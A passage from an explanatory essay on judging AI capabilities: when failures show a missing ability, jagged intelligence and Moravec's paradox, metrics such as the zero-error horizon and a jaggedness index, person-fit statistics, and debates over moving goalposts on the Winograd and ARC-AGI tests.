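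The result on River Crossing was the opposite. When tested only on solvable puzzles, Gemini could take 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. The solution takes nearly 200 crossings but is simple, because one pair can ferry all the others over, one pair at a time. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves therefore did not predict difficulty well, and a large part of the original River Crossing result came from the impossible puzzles.

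The program for 15 disks is harder to interpret. It shows that the models could state the method, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so they may have remembered the code. Shojaee and colleagues had excluded tools because they wanted to test whether a model could carry out the steps itself rather than recall a program. That is a real ability, and the models of early 2025 were bad at it on long problems. But being unable to carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake is a much narrower weakness than being unable to reason. Many people who understand the puzzle would probably make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves. None of the models in this exchange is newer than mid-2025, so the results don't show where today's models would start to fail.

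### When a failure does show that an ability is missing

Removing obstacles from a test makes a failure stronger evidence of a missing ability. Suppose a system without the ability fails 95% of the time, and a system with it fails 40% of the time because the test is awkward. A failure then favours the conclusion that the ability is missing by only 2.4 to 1. If researchers remove enough obstacles to bring the 40% down to 2%, a failure favours that conclusion by nearly 50 to 1.

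A failure is good evidence of a missing ability when it meets these conditions:

1. The task has a solution, and the graders would recognise it.
2. The system fails repeatedly, including on versions with different wording, names or numbers.
3. It still fails after researchers have dealt with the likely obstacles, for example by changing the format, allowing more computation or giving a few examples.
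4. It passes a control task that makes the same incidental demands but doesn't need the ability.
5. The conclusion covers only the kind of system that the researchers tested, under similar conditions.

The car wash answer meets the first condition. GPT-5 was right in seven of ten runs, so it doesn't meet the second. The models that kept choosing to walk come closer to meeting it, but felix089's poll used a single question with two permitted answers, so it can't show whether they would do better with a different wording or fail a matched control.

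Firestone describes a failure that meets the conditions much better. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks on simple drawings of abstract shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. In one version of the same-or-different task, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. The networks' success on the other tasks rules out most problems with the format. The drawings didn't obviously favour humans either, since ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks.

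We can reasonably conclude that those nine networks lacked the ability. The researchers who trained them concluded more broadly that networks of this type, in which information flows only forwards, have a "fundamental inability" to learn such relations efficiently and robustly. That is harder to establish from nine examples. Funke, Borowski and colleagues later studied visual reasoning tasks in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021) and found that a network might not need feedback connections to solve them, contrary to earlier suggestions.

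## Failing easy tasks while passing hard ones

When a model fails at something a child could do, people often conclude that it can't really do the harder things it seems to do either. This inference is usually sound when it's about a person. Someone who can't add 3 and 4 almost certainly can't do calculus, because people learn addition first and need it for calculus. But the inference is sound for a machine only if roughly the same tasks are easy for it as for people.

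### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level. But he thought it "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

In *The Universal Robot*, Hans Moravec estimated that average computers were roughly a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. To illustrate the arithmetic, he described how William Shanks spent several years calculating pi to 707 digits by hand. Shanks published the result in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months.

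Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so human brains are extremely good at both, and people don't notice how difficult they are. Moravec believed that abstract thought, which may be less than 100,000 years old, isn't especially difficult in itself and only seems so because people are still bad at it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that nobody has tested this. A test would need a broad sample of tasks, with a measure of how hard each one is for people and for AI. Researchers instead tend to discuss only two of the four possible combinations:

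| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Tic-tac-toe, measuring how bright an image is | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Tasks that are easy for both people and AI are too trivial to mention, and there is too little progress to report on tasks that are hard for both. Suppose there were 100 tasks in each of these two groups, 100 that were easy for people but hard for AI, and 100 that were hard for people but easy for AI. Across all 400, how hard a task was for people wouldn't help predict how hard it was for AI. But someone who looked only at the last two groups would find a perfect inverse relationship. Examples that spread online are filtered in a similar way.

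Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning about the real world depends on common sense, so it may not be a separate, recent skill that a machine could learn without the older ones. Computer vision was also a standard example of the paradox until it improved dramatically around 2012. He suggests that quick, accurate feedback may matter more than a skill's evolutionary age. AI's recent successes in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, fit that suggestion.

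The objection works against the strong version of the paradox, which says that whatever people find hard will be easy for AI and vice versa. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that tasks can rank very differently in difficulty for AI than for people. A few clear examples are enough to establish that claim, however people chose them.

### Where the word "jagged" comes from

O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the current vocabulary to a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, based on a randomised trial of AI's effects on knowledge workers. They described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem about equally difficult.

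In a July 2024 post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the term "jagged intelligence" to describe how the best models could solve complex mathematics problems but struggle with what he called very dumb ones. For example, one model gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied with a link to their paper, and Karpathy said he might have come across it.

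The meaning shifted slightly between Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who described tasks that look equally hard, and Karpathy, who described models that passed a hard task and failed an easy one. Only Karpathy's version directly challenges the inference that a model that fails an easy task must also lack a harder ability.

### Whether skills go together in AI

Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, gives a reason why that inference might fail. "For humans, one kind of skill can often predict abilities at similar skills," she writes, but she thinks this isn't true of AI. Her examples include systems that beat people at advanced mathematics but fail some elementary-school problems, and systems that answer a question perfectly in one wording but struggle when it is reworded.

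We can state the argument using likelihood ratios. Suppose that 40% of people who can't solve a university problem also fail a simple question, compared with only 1% of people who can. Failing the simple question is then 40-to-1 evidence that a person can't solve the university problem. Now suppose that models fail the simple question 12% of the time if they can't solve the university problem and 10% of the time if they can. For a model, the same failure is only 1.2-to-1 evidence.

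If Mitchell is right, critics can't use a model's failure on an easy task to disprove its ability at a hard one, and advocates can't assume that a model that succeeds at a hard task will also succeed at an easy one. Employers assume that a person who passes a bar exam can do many things the exam doesn't test, such as read a calendar, but they aren't justified in assuming this of a model with the same score.

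Some evidence seems to contradict Mitchell. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single underlying score typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation between people. The figures for AI are higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer reports 90% for 19 models on five. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found that one capability score predicts most benchmark results well. Exceptions include Claude models, which tend to be strong at coding and weaker at vision and mathematics.

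Part of this is an effect of time. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, so any two benchmarks will rise together. He also looked at shorter periods, using four benchmarks, and found that the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. The second figure comes from only four models, so it's weak evidence that skills are separating.

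Using these figures against Mitchell also has a more basic problem, which is that models' scores on two tests can rise together even when every model does much better on one test than the other. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on mathematics, and 10, 25 and 40 on picture puzzles. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so you could predict a new model's puzzle score from its mathematics score. Yet the best model is excellent at mathematics and poor at the puzzles, and its 40 would look absurd if most people scored 90 on them.

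So Mitchell's claim is too strong if it means that a model's score in one area doesn't help predict its score in another. But the inference from easy failures depends on tasks having the same order of difficulty for a model as for people. Researchers can check this by comparing individual questions.

*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models and children on six cognitive tasks. Tasks that were harder for children were generally harder for models too, and the better models resembled children more closely in this respect. Within a task, though, how hard a question was for children was only weakly related to how hard it was for models. Children did better than the models at addition and worse at fractions. Children also found it easier to mentally rotate flat shapes than solid ones, while models did better with solid shapes.

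*The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed, and the researchers could find no single explanation. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that questions that are hard for students are often trivial for models. When models estimated how hard questions would be for students, their estimates agreed with each other much more than with the students' results.

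How hard a question is for people therefore only roughly predicts whether a model will get it wrong. A model's failure on an easy question is still some evidence that it lacks a harder ability, but much weaker evidence than the same failure would be for a person.

### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails the easiest one

A small experiment shows how a system can come to fail easy tasks while passing hard ones. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

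Bhatia first invented a language with 17 symbols: one for each of the 15 tiles, one for the empty square, and a full stop to mark the end. Each "sentence" begins with 16 symbols that describe the starting board, followed by the tiles to move, in order. He generated a million random boards, solved them with an ordinary algorithm, and trained the model to predict the next symbol in these solutions. The model uses the same kind of network as ChatGPT but was not trained on any human language.

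He then tested the model on 3,000 new random boards. It played exactly the algorithm's moves on 2,996 of them and solved two more by a different route, for a success rate of 99.9%. It can't have memorised the answers, because it had trained on a million boards and the puzzle has more than ten trillion.

Next, Bhatia gave the model a board one move from being solved. It made a few moves, then lost by trying to move a tile that couldn't move. When he gave it a board that was already solved, it failed in the same way instead of stopping. The model had given its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

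The model failed on easy boards because they almost never occur at random, just as a shuffled pack of cards almost never comes out in order. Only about one board in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so there is only about a 28% chance that the million training boards included even one. Boards one move from solved are much rarer. The model had no examples of how to solve a starting board that was nearly in order.

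The model had plenty of practice at the final move. Every solution passes through a position one move from the end, so the model must have finished from such a position in nearly all of its 3,000 tests. But it had always reached that position after a long series of moves from a scrambled board, and nothing in its training resembled a sentence that began there.

This experiment refutes the claim that the model can solve every board, and the general claim that any system that solves the hard cases of a problem can solve the easy ones. It doesn't refute the claim that the model solves 99.9% of random boards, because failing every board within 20 moves of being solved would lower that rate by only about 0.00003 percentage points. A tester who drew another 3,000 random boards would have only a 0.1% chance of seeing one of these easy boards.

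A critic who saw only the failure on the one-move board would naturally make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model couldn't solve the 15 puzzle, when it could solve almost all of the ten trillion boards.

The experiment can't show how often large commercial models fail this way. They train on far more varied material, which includes many easy problems, and a developer who notices a gap can add examples to fill it, as KataGo's developers did. But in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that leading models are uneven for a similar reason, because progress is faster where training data and tests are plentiful. Much of what people do in their heads, such as noticing that a plan isn't working, rarely gets written down, so models have little to learn it from.

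In one example, Mineault and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to build an app for practising three chess endgames, each of which the player can win in one move. The models wrote good code for a board with draggable pieces, which a novice programmer might find difficult. But they often filled it with impossible positions, while a novice would at least have checked that the endgames worked. Mineault and colleagues expect newer models to avoid this particular mistake.

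### Where a model's errors begin

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, looked for the smallest problems that a leading model gets wrong. Sato's measure, the *zero-error horizon* (unrelated to METR's time horizon), is the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. With a higher horizon, the claim that the model is always right holds for a wider range of sizes, and the first failure beyond that range shows where the claim stops being true.

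GPT-5.2's results varied greatly between tasks. Its zero-error horizon for multiplication was 126, meaning it got all 15,876 products of numbers from 1 to 126 right. It then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. Asked whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s, it was right for all 30 strings of up to four digits but wrong for 11000. It also judged an 11-character string of brackets to be balanced, although no string with an odd number of brackets can be balanced.

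Sato notes that the same model could write code to simulate complex fluid dynamics, and he worries that an AI managing a nuclear reactor could misread a five-digit status code. This is a fair warning against trusting a model with simple steps because it can do complex ones. But the "can't" in the title is stronger than the main results support, since they come from one fixed prompt for each task. The multiplication prompt, for instance, asked for only the answer. A calculator would also have prevented the multiplication errors. The bracket errors are more serious, because a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering often got a similar string wrong too.

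The zero-error horizon is designed to be sensitive to a single mistake. If a model makes no mistakes up to size 100 and a slightly different version makes its first at size 10, the horizon falls from 100 to 9. This makes it useful for warning of failures but poor for measuring progress. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, for example, the version with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) had a horizon of 15, while the version with 1.5 billion had a horizon of 20, even though the larger model got more multiplication problems right overall.

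### An index of jaggedness

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a way to put a number on how uneven a model is. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start by comparing the model with people on each task:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of human scores, a measure of how much people vary. A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation better than the average person. To stop a few superhuman results from dominating, they limit z to a range such as −3 to 3. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the z values across N tasks:

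J = √( (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

where z̄ is the average of the z values. A model that is equally far above the human average on every task has an index of 0, and so does one that is equally far below it on every task. Morris and colleagues call such a model smooth. People are uneven too, so the index measures how far a model's strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human pattern.

They work through an example with two tests, the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

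| Model | AIME score, out of 15 | z | ARC-AGI-1 score | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and its index is lower because it improved more at the puzzles. Morris and colleagues rightly offer this comparison only as an illustration of the method. With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two z values, so it depends entirely on the choice of tasks, and a different pair could have shown Gemini becoming more jagged.

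The two human groups aren't comparable either. The mathematics baseline comes from competition entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3.

Even perfect scores wouldn't make a model smooth on this measure. With 15 out of 15 on the AIME and 100% on ARC-AGI-1, its z values would be 2.50 and 1.57, for an index of 0.47. The two z values would differ because of how the human scores are spread. A larger, better-chosen set of tasks would make the index more meaningful, but each test's maximum score would still affect it.

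The index also does not measure uneven performance within a task. If it counted the 15 puzzle as a single task, Bhatia's model would get one excellent average score, which would hide its failure on the easiest board.

Even a complete profile may not match a particular user's experience. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that many benchmarks weight every area equally, whereas a user's experience depends on how much of their work falls in each area. Suppose a model fails 1% of tasks in nine areas and 30% in a tenth. Its average failure rate is 3.9%, but someone with half their tasks in the tenth area will see it fail 15.5% of the time.

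### Whether the gaps are closing

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known large study of errors on easy questions, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest of them from 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. They used surveys to estimate how likely an average person would be to fail each question.

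Models made more mistakes on the questions that people expected to be harder, but with few exceptions, they also made mistakes on even the easiest ones. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones, though it got almost all the easy science questions right. Zhou and colleagues suggested that developers were training models on more difficult material to raise their benchmark scores. They didn't test models that use tools or reason at length before answering.

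The title "Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" also refers to a change in how often models answer. Early models often gave no usable answer, while later ones nearly always gave a plausible one. The later models were right more often, but they also gave more wrong answers that a user might believe.

In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether models that can solve a hard question can also solve an easier one, using pairs of questions in which one was strictly harder than the other. GPT-4 had the highest consistency score, 92.2%, which is roughly how often it could solve the easier question when it could solve the harder one. Stronger models were usually more consistent. Success on the harder question therefore made success on the easier one likely but not certain, and GPT-4's score was high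 partly because it could solve most of the easier questions anyway.

Some apparent failures on easy questions come from mistakes in the test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reviewed simple benchmarks by hand and removed or corrected faulty questions. On most of them, bad questions or wrong answer keys had caused the majority of the models' supposed errors. Even after the corrections, almost every model made genuine errors on almost every benchmark.

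Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent data on whether the gaps are closing. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, they gave six Gemini models nine tests of vocabulary, memory and reasoning, loosely modelled on a standard IQ test.

| Model | Lowest of nine scores | Highest of nine scores | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 96% | 67 |
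| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28% | 97% | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 98% | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 100% | 38 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 69% | 100% | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 100% | 20 |

The gap shrank by more than two thirds, but some of that was inevitable because the best scores began near 100% and had little room to rise, so any improvement elsewhere would narrow the gap. Four of the nine tests, all of memory, no longer distinguish between the newest models. Progress was still very uneven when measured in odds. The odds of a right answer rose 44-fold on algebra word problems, but only about threefold on finding the missing part of a picture.

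Galatzer-Levy and colleagues emphasise this unevenness and suggest that it may come from fundamental limits in how the models are built, but their own results give reason to doubt this. In one of their main examples, models did much better at algebra in words than at the same kind in pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% in words and 69% in pictures, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97% on both. Finding the missing part of a picture is a better candidate for a lasting weakness, though even there the score rose from 53% to 80%. That test had only 49 pictures, so the newer model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%.

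The gap between people and leading models on Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 also closed within a year of the test's release. So known gaps seem to be closing, often within one or two model generations. It's harder to say whether models are becoming less jagged overall, because developers can work on a weakness once a test has exposed it. The remaining gaps are more likely to be where nobody has tested.

### How test theory finds an odd pattern of answers

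People who design exams have long had to deal with test-takers who miss easy questions and get hard ones right. A common approach, item response theory, estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. METR's curve has much the same form, with the logarithm of a model's time horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty.

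Once the designers have these estimates, they can calculate how probable a person's whole pattern of answers is. A *person-fit statistic*, often written Zh, compares this with what is normal for someone of that ability:

Zh = (ln L − E) / S

L is the probability of the actual pattern, and E and S are the average and standard deviation of ln L for people of the same ability. A value far below zero means the pattern is much less probable than expected.

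Suppose a person taking a six-question test has a 95%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 5% chance of getting the respective questions right. The table shows four ways they could get exactly three right, with the easiest question first.

| Answers, from easiest to hardest | Probability of this pattern | Zh |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong | 21% | 0.95 |
| Wrong, right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 0.7% | −1.8 |
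| Wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, right | 0.06% | −3.8 |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right, right | 0.002% | −6.7 |

A common rule flags any result below −1.96. Missing the easiest question isn't enough to be flagged, but missing it and getting the hardest one right is. The statistic is more dependable on real tests, which have many more questions.

A flag shows that a student's answers are unusual but doesn't identify the cause. The student might have copied the hard answers, guessed luckily, rushed through the easy questions or learned the subject in an unusual order. In each case the total score is a poor summary of what the student knows, so an examiner would look at the individual answers before relying on the total.

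*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applies this method to language models on medical questions. The method flagged models at every level of accuracy, so a good score didn't rule out an odd pattern of answers. Most of the weaker models that got at least three very hard questions right fell below the threshold. An ordinary benchmark would have counted those answers as competence.

In that study, a question was very hard if fewer than 20% of the models answered it correctly, so the method identified models that were unusual compared with other models. A weakness that all models share would make a question count as hard, and failing it would look normal. If hundreds of chatbots all advised people to walk to the car wash, a comparison among chatbots would flag the few that correctly said to drive. Testers have to measure difficulty on people to find failures that are strange by human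 standards. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) sets out a method for this, which checks whether a model gives the right answer a higher probability on questions that more people get right.

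## When changing a test counts as moving the goalposts

When models start passing a test they used to fail, critics often propose a harder one, and advocates accuse them of moving the goalposts. The charge is that a critic called a test decisive, then replaced it after a model passed, without changing their conclusion.

Someone who accepts a test's result and changes their mind can propose a harder test without moving the goalposts. The charge also applies only when the same person changes the test. If one critic in 1980 thought only a thinking machine could win at chess, and another critic today thinks only a thinking machine could write a great novel, neither has moved the goalposts.

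### Learning that a test was a poor one

It is reasonable to replace a test when systems turn out to be able to pass it without the ability it was supposed to measure. Suppose a critic believes that 99% of systems with common sense would pass a certain test, and only 5% of systems without it. A pass favours common sense by about 20 to 1, and a failure favours its absence by 95 to 1. If someone then discovers a trick that lets 60% of systems without common sense pass, a pass favours common sense by only 1.65 to 1, but a failure still favours its absence by 40 to 1.

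So a critic can consistently take failures on a test seriously and give passes little weight, as long as something besides the pass supports the 60% figure. A critic who argues that the test must be bad because a model without common sense passed it has assumed the conclusion, and could dismiss any test the same way.

Three questions help to tell a fair revision from a moved goalpost:

1. Did the person call the test decisive before a model passed it?
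2. Is the reason for rejecting the test independent of the result? It is if the person gave it earlier, or if it rests on evidence other than the pass.
3. Could a model pass the new test, and would the person then change their conclusion?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied the same problem in the history of science. Scientists rarely abandon a central theory because of one awkward observation, and usually change some assumption around it instead. Lakatos thought this was reasonable when the change predicted something new, and he called a change *ad hoc* if it only protected the theory. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where to look, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Astronomers tried the same explanation for Mercury's orbit, but nobody found the extra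 planet, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit without one.

A critic who says a model passed because it had seen the answers in training is predicting that it will do worse on fresh questions. Someone who says "It passed, but it doesn't really understand" hasn't made a prediction until they add what the model will fail at. Lakatos also judged changes as a series. If defenders of a theory keep adjusting it to fit results they didn't foresee, that pattern counts against the theory even if each adjustment seems reasonable.

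### Chess, the AI effect and the Riemann hypothesis

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess.

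After computers mastered chess, many people decided that it had not required intelligence after all. This is the *AI effect*, the tendency to stop counting a skill as intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described it by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Under that definition, no test could show that a machine is intelligent, because any skill it demonstrated would stop counting.

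Hofstadter's own revision was fairer. "I used to think chess required thought," he told The New York Times in 1996, after Deep Blue first won a game against Kasparov. He had to give up either the belief that chess requires general intelligence or the belief that Deep Blue had none. He openly gave up the first, because it was easy to confirm that Deep Blue could only play chess.

The same argument came back in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, described the result, like Deep Blue's victory, as an amazing feat that might not generalise. He pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that it relied on the proof-checking program Lean and a library of over two million lines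 of formal mathematics. Few other fields have anything similar.

Marcus predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, so his reason predates the result. It can also be tested, since fast progress in a field without checkable answers would count against it. The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Claude can do many things besides mathematics.

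De Toffoli and Duede come closer to moving the goalposts in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They want a new ideal of proof, as something people can share, understand and gain insight from. They accept that mathematicians widely regard formal, machine-checkable proofs as the gold standard, and they propose the change after AI has met that standard. In their defence, mathematicians had already complained about the lack of insight in the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which relied on a computer to check many cases. It is reasonable to want understanding as well as truth, but the open question was whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the proof settles that.

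Some advocates had named the Riemann hypothesis beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, as saying that people had named it more often than any other challenge as a warning sign of dangerous AI. Yudkowsky adds that with earlier successes, it was fair to ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That doubt is much weaker when people chose the problem years in advance.

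### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a test of common sense. One of its best-known questions is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "small" replaces "big". Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern tried to choose questions that a program couldn't answer from statistics about which words go together. They thought a machine that answered such questions reliably would very probably be doing what we call thinking in a person.

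At a 2016 contest, the best program scored 58%, when guessing would have scored about 45%. By 2019, language models were scoring over 90%.

In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues had already judged that word associations gave away the answers to 37 of the 273 questions they examined. A year later Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues collected about 44,000 new questions, called the set WinoGrande, and filtered out many that a program could guess from such clues. A model that scored 90% on the original questions got at most 79% on the filtered ones, while people got 94%. Part of that drop occurred because the filter removed questions that a similar model could easily answer.

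In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis, Morgenstern, Marcus and two colleagues accepted that AI had beaten the test, but argued that it had not measured common sense as its designers had hoped. Two of the five had earlier called the test nearly decisive, and other researchers had found the problem they cited before models scored highly. Models could also pass the replacement test, WinoGrande, on which OpenAI reported a score of 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. Changing the test looks much more like learning than moving the goalposts here, though critics who still thought that models lacked common sense needed new evidence.

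### The ARC-AGI tests

People argue most about ARC-AGI, the series of tests that François Chollet started in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains what each version was for. The table adds early and later scores.

| Version | What its authors meant it to test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Working out a new rule from a few examples, where memorised knowledge is no help | About 20% (contest winner, 2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
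| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with longer chains of reasoning | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Exploring a game, working out its goal and planning, without instructions | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

Chollet did not call the original test decisive, and his 2019 paper warned that nobody had yet established its validity. But his foundation treated failures on it as important evidence. The test had gone unbeaten through a five-month contest with a $600,000 grand prize, and in early December 2024 *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) called this "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". OpenAI announced o3's score later that month.

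If ARC-AGI's survival was strong evidence that nobody had a solution, o3's score was evidence that somebody now did. The foundation accepted this and now credits o1 and o3 with the first signs of "fluid intelligence", its term for solving unfamiliar problems. Only weeks after o3's result, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead questioned whether ARC-AGI was suitable for measuring intelligence and outlined a new benchmark. It also noted that o3 had used computing worth an estimated $346,000, far more than the contest allowed. This objection is partly independent of o3's score, because the contest had limited computing before anyone saw it.

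The foundation says it retired the first two versions because it believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 referred to puzzle colours by their usual ARC code numbers, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or the code. This suggests that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but it does not show how much of the model's score came from that.

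The timing also counts in the foundation's favour. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the foundation released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, and the winner of that year's contest on ARC-AGI-2 scored only 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) then listed the abilities the new test would require, including exploration, planning and memory. The foundation had therefore chosen its next test while the current one was still hard. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the foundation also kept its 85% threshold for the grand prize, which four teams passed on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026.

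The new test carried a real risk of being beaten. The foundation said in advance that an AI would beat ARC-AGI-3 if it used as few actions as people do, on average, in games it had never seen. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model had used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

The problem is the unchanging conclusion that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has not arrived. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It describes the gap between AI and AGI as "definitionally a moving target", so new versions of the test are part of the plan. Chollet has said that AGI will be here when nobody can make tests that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That is possible in principle, but designers who search long enough will probably find some gap, so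 one more hard test is weak evidence of how large the gap is.

How long each test lasts is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 at most 20 months and ARC-AGI-3 about six months on the adapted setup. The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 paper states that machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation" leading to paradigm-shifting innovation are well out of reach. Astra's results are a reason to reconsider the part about adaptation, though they don't settle the part about innovation.

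### Which setup counts

To play the games in ARC-AGI-3, a model needs software, often called a harness, that shows it each game and passes on its moves. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly, OpenAI objected to the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's preferred harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The ARC Prize Foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on OpenAI's preferred one.

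Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness with the higher score. The harness does explain the difference between the two scores, but it helps the model remember its own reasoning, and the model still has to work out the rules of the game. People playing the games remember their reasoning too.

OpenAI complained only after a bad result, which is a reason for suspicion. But anyone could check its claim that the same model would do better with its reasoning preserved, and when it was, the scores tripled. The foundation handled the dispute well by publishing both results. It would be unfair to compare one company's adapted score with another's standard score.

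### When advocates change the standard

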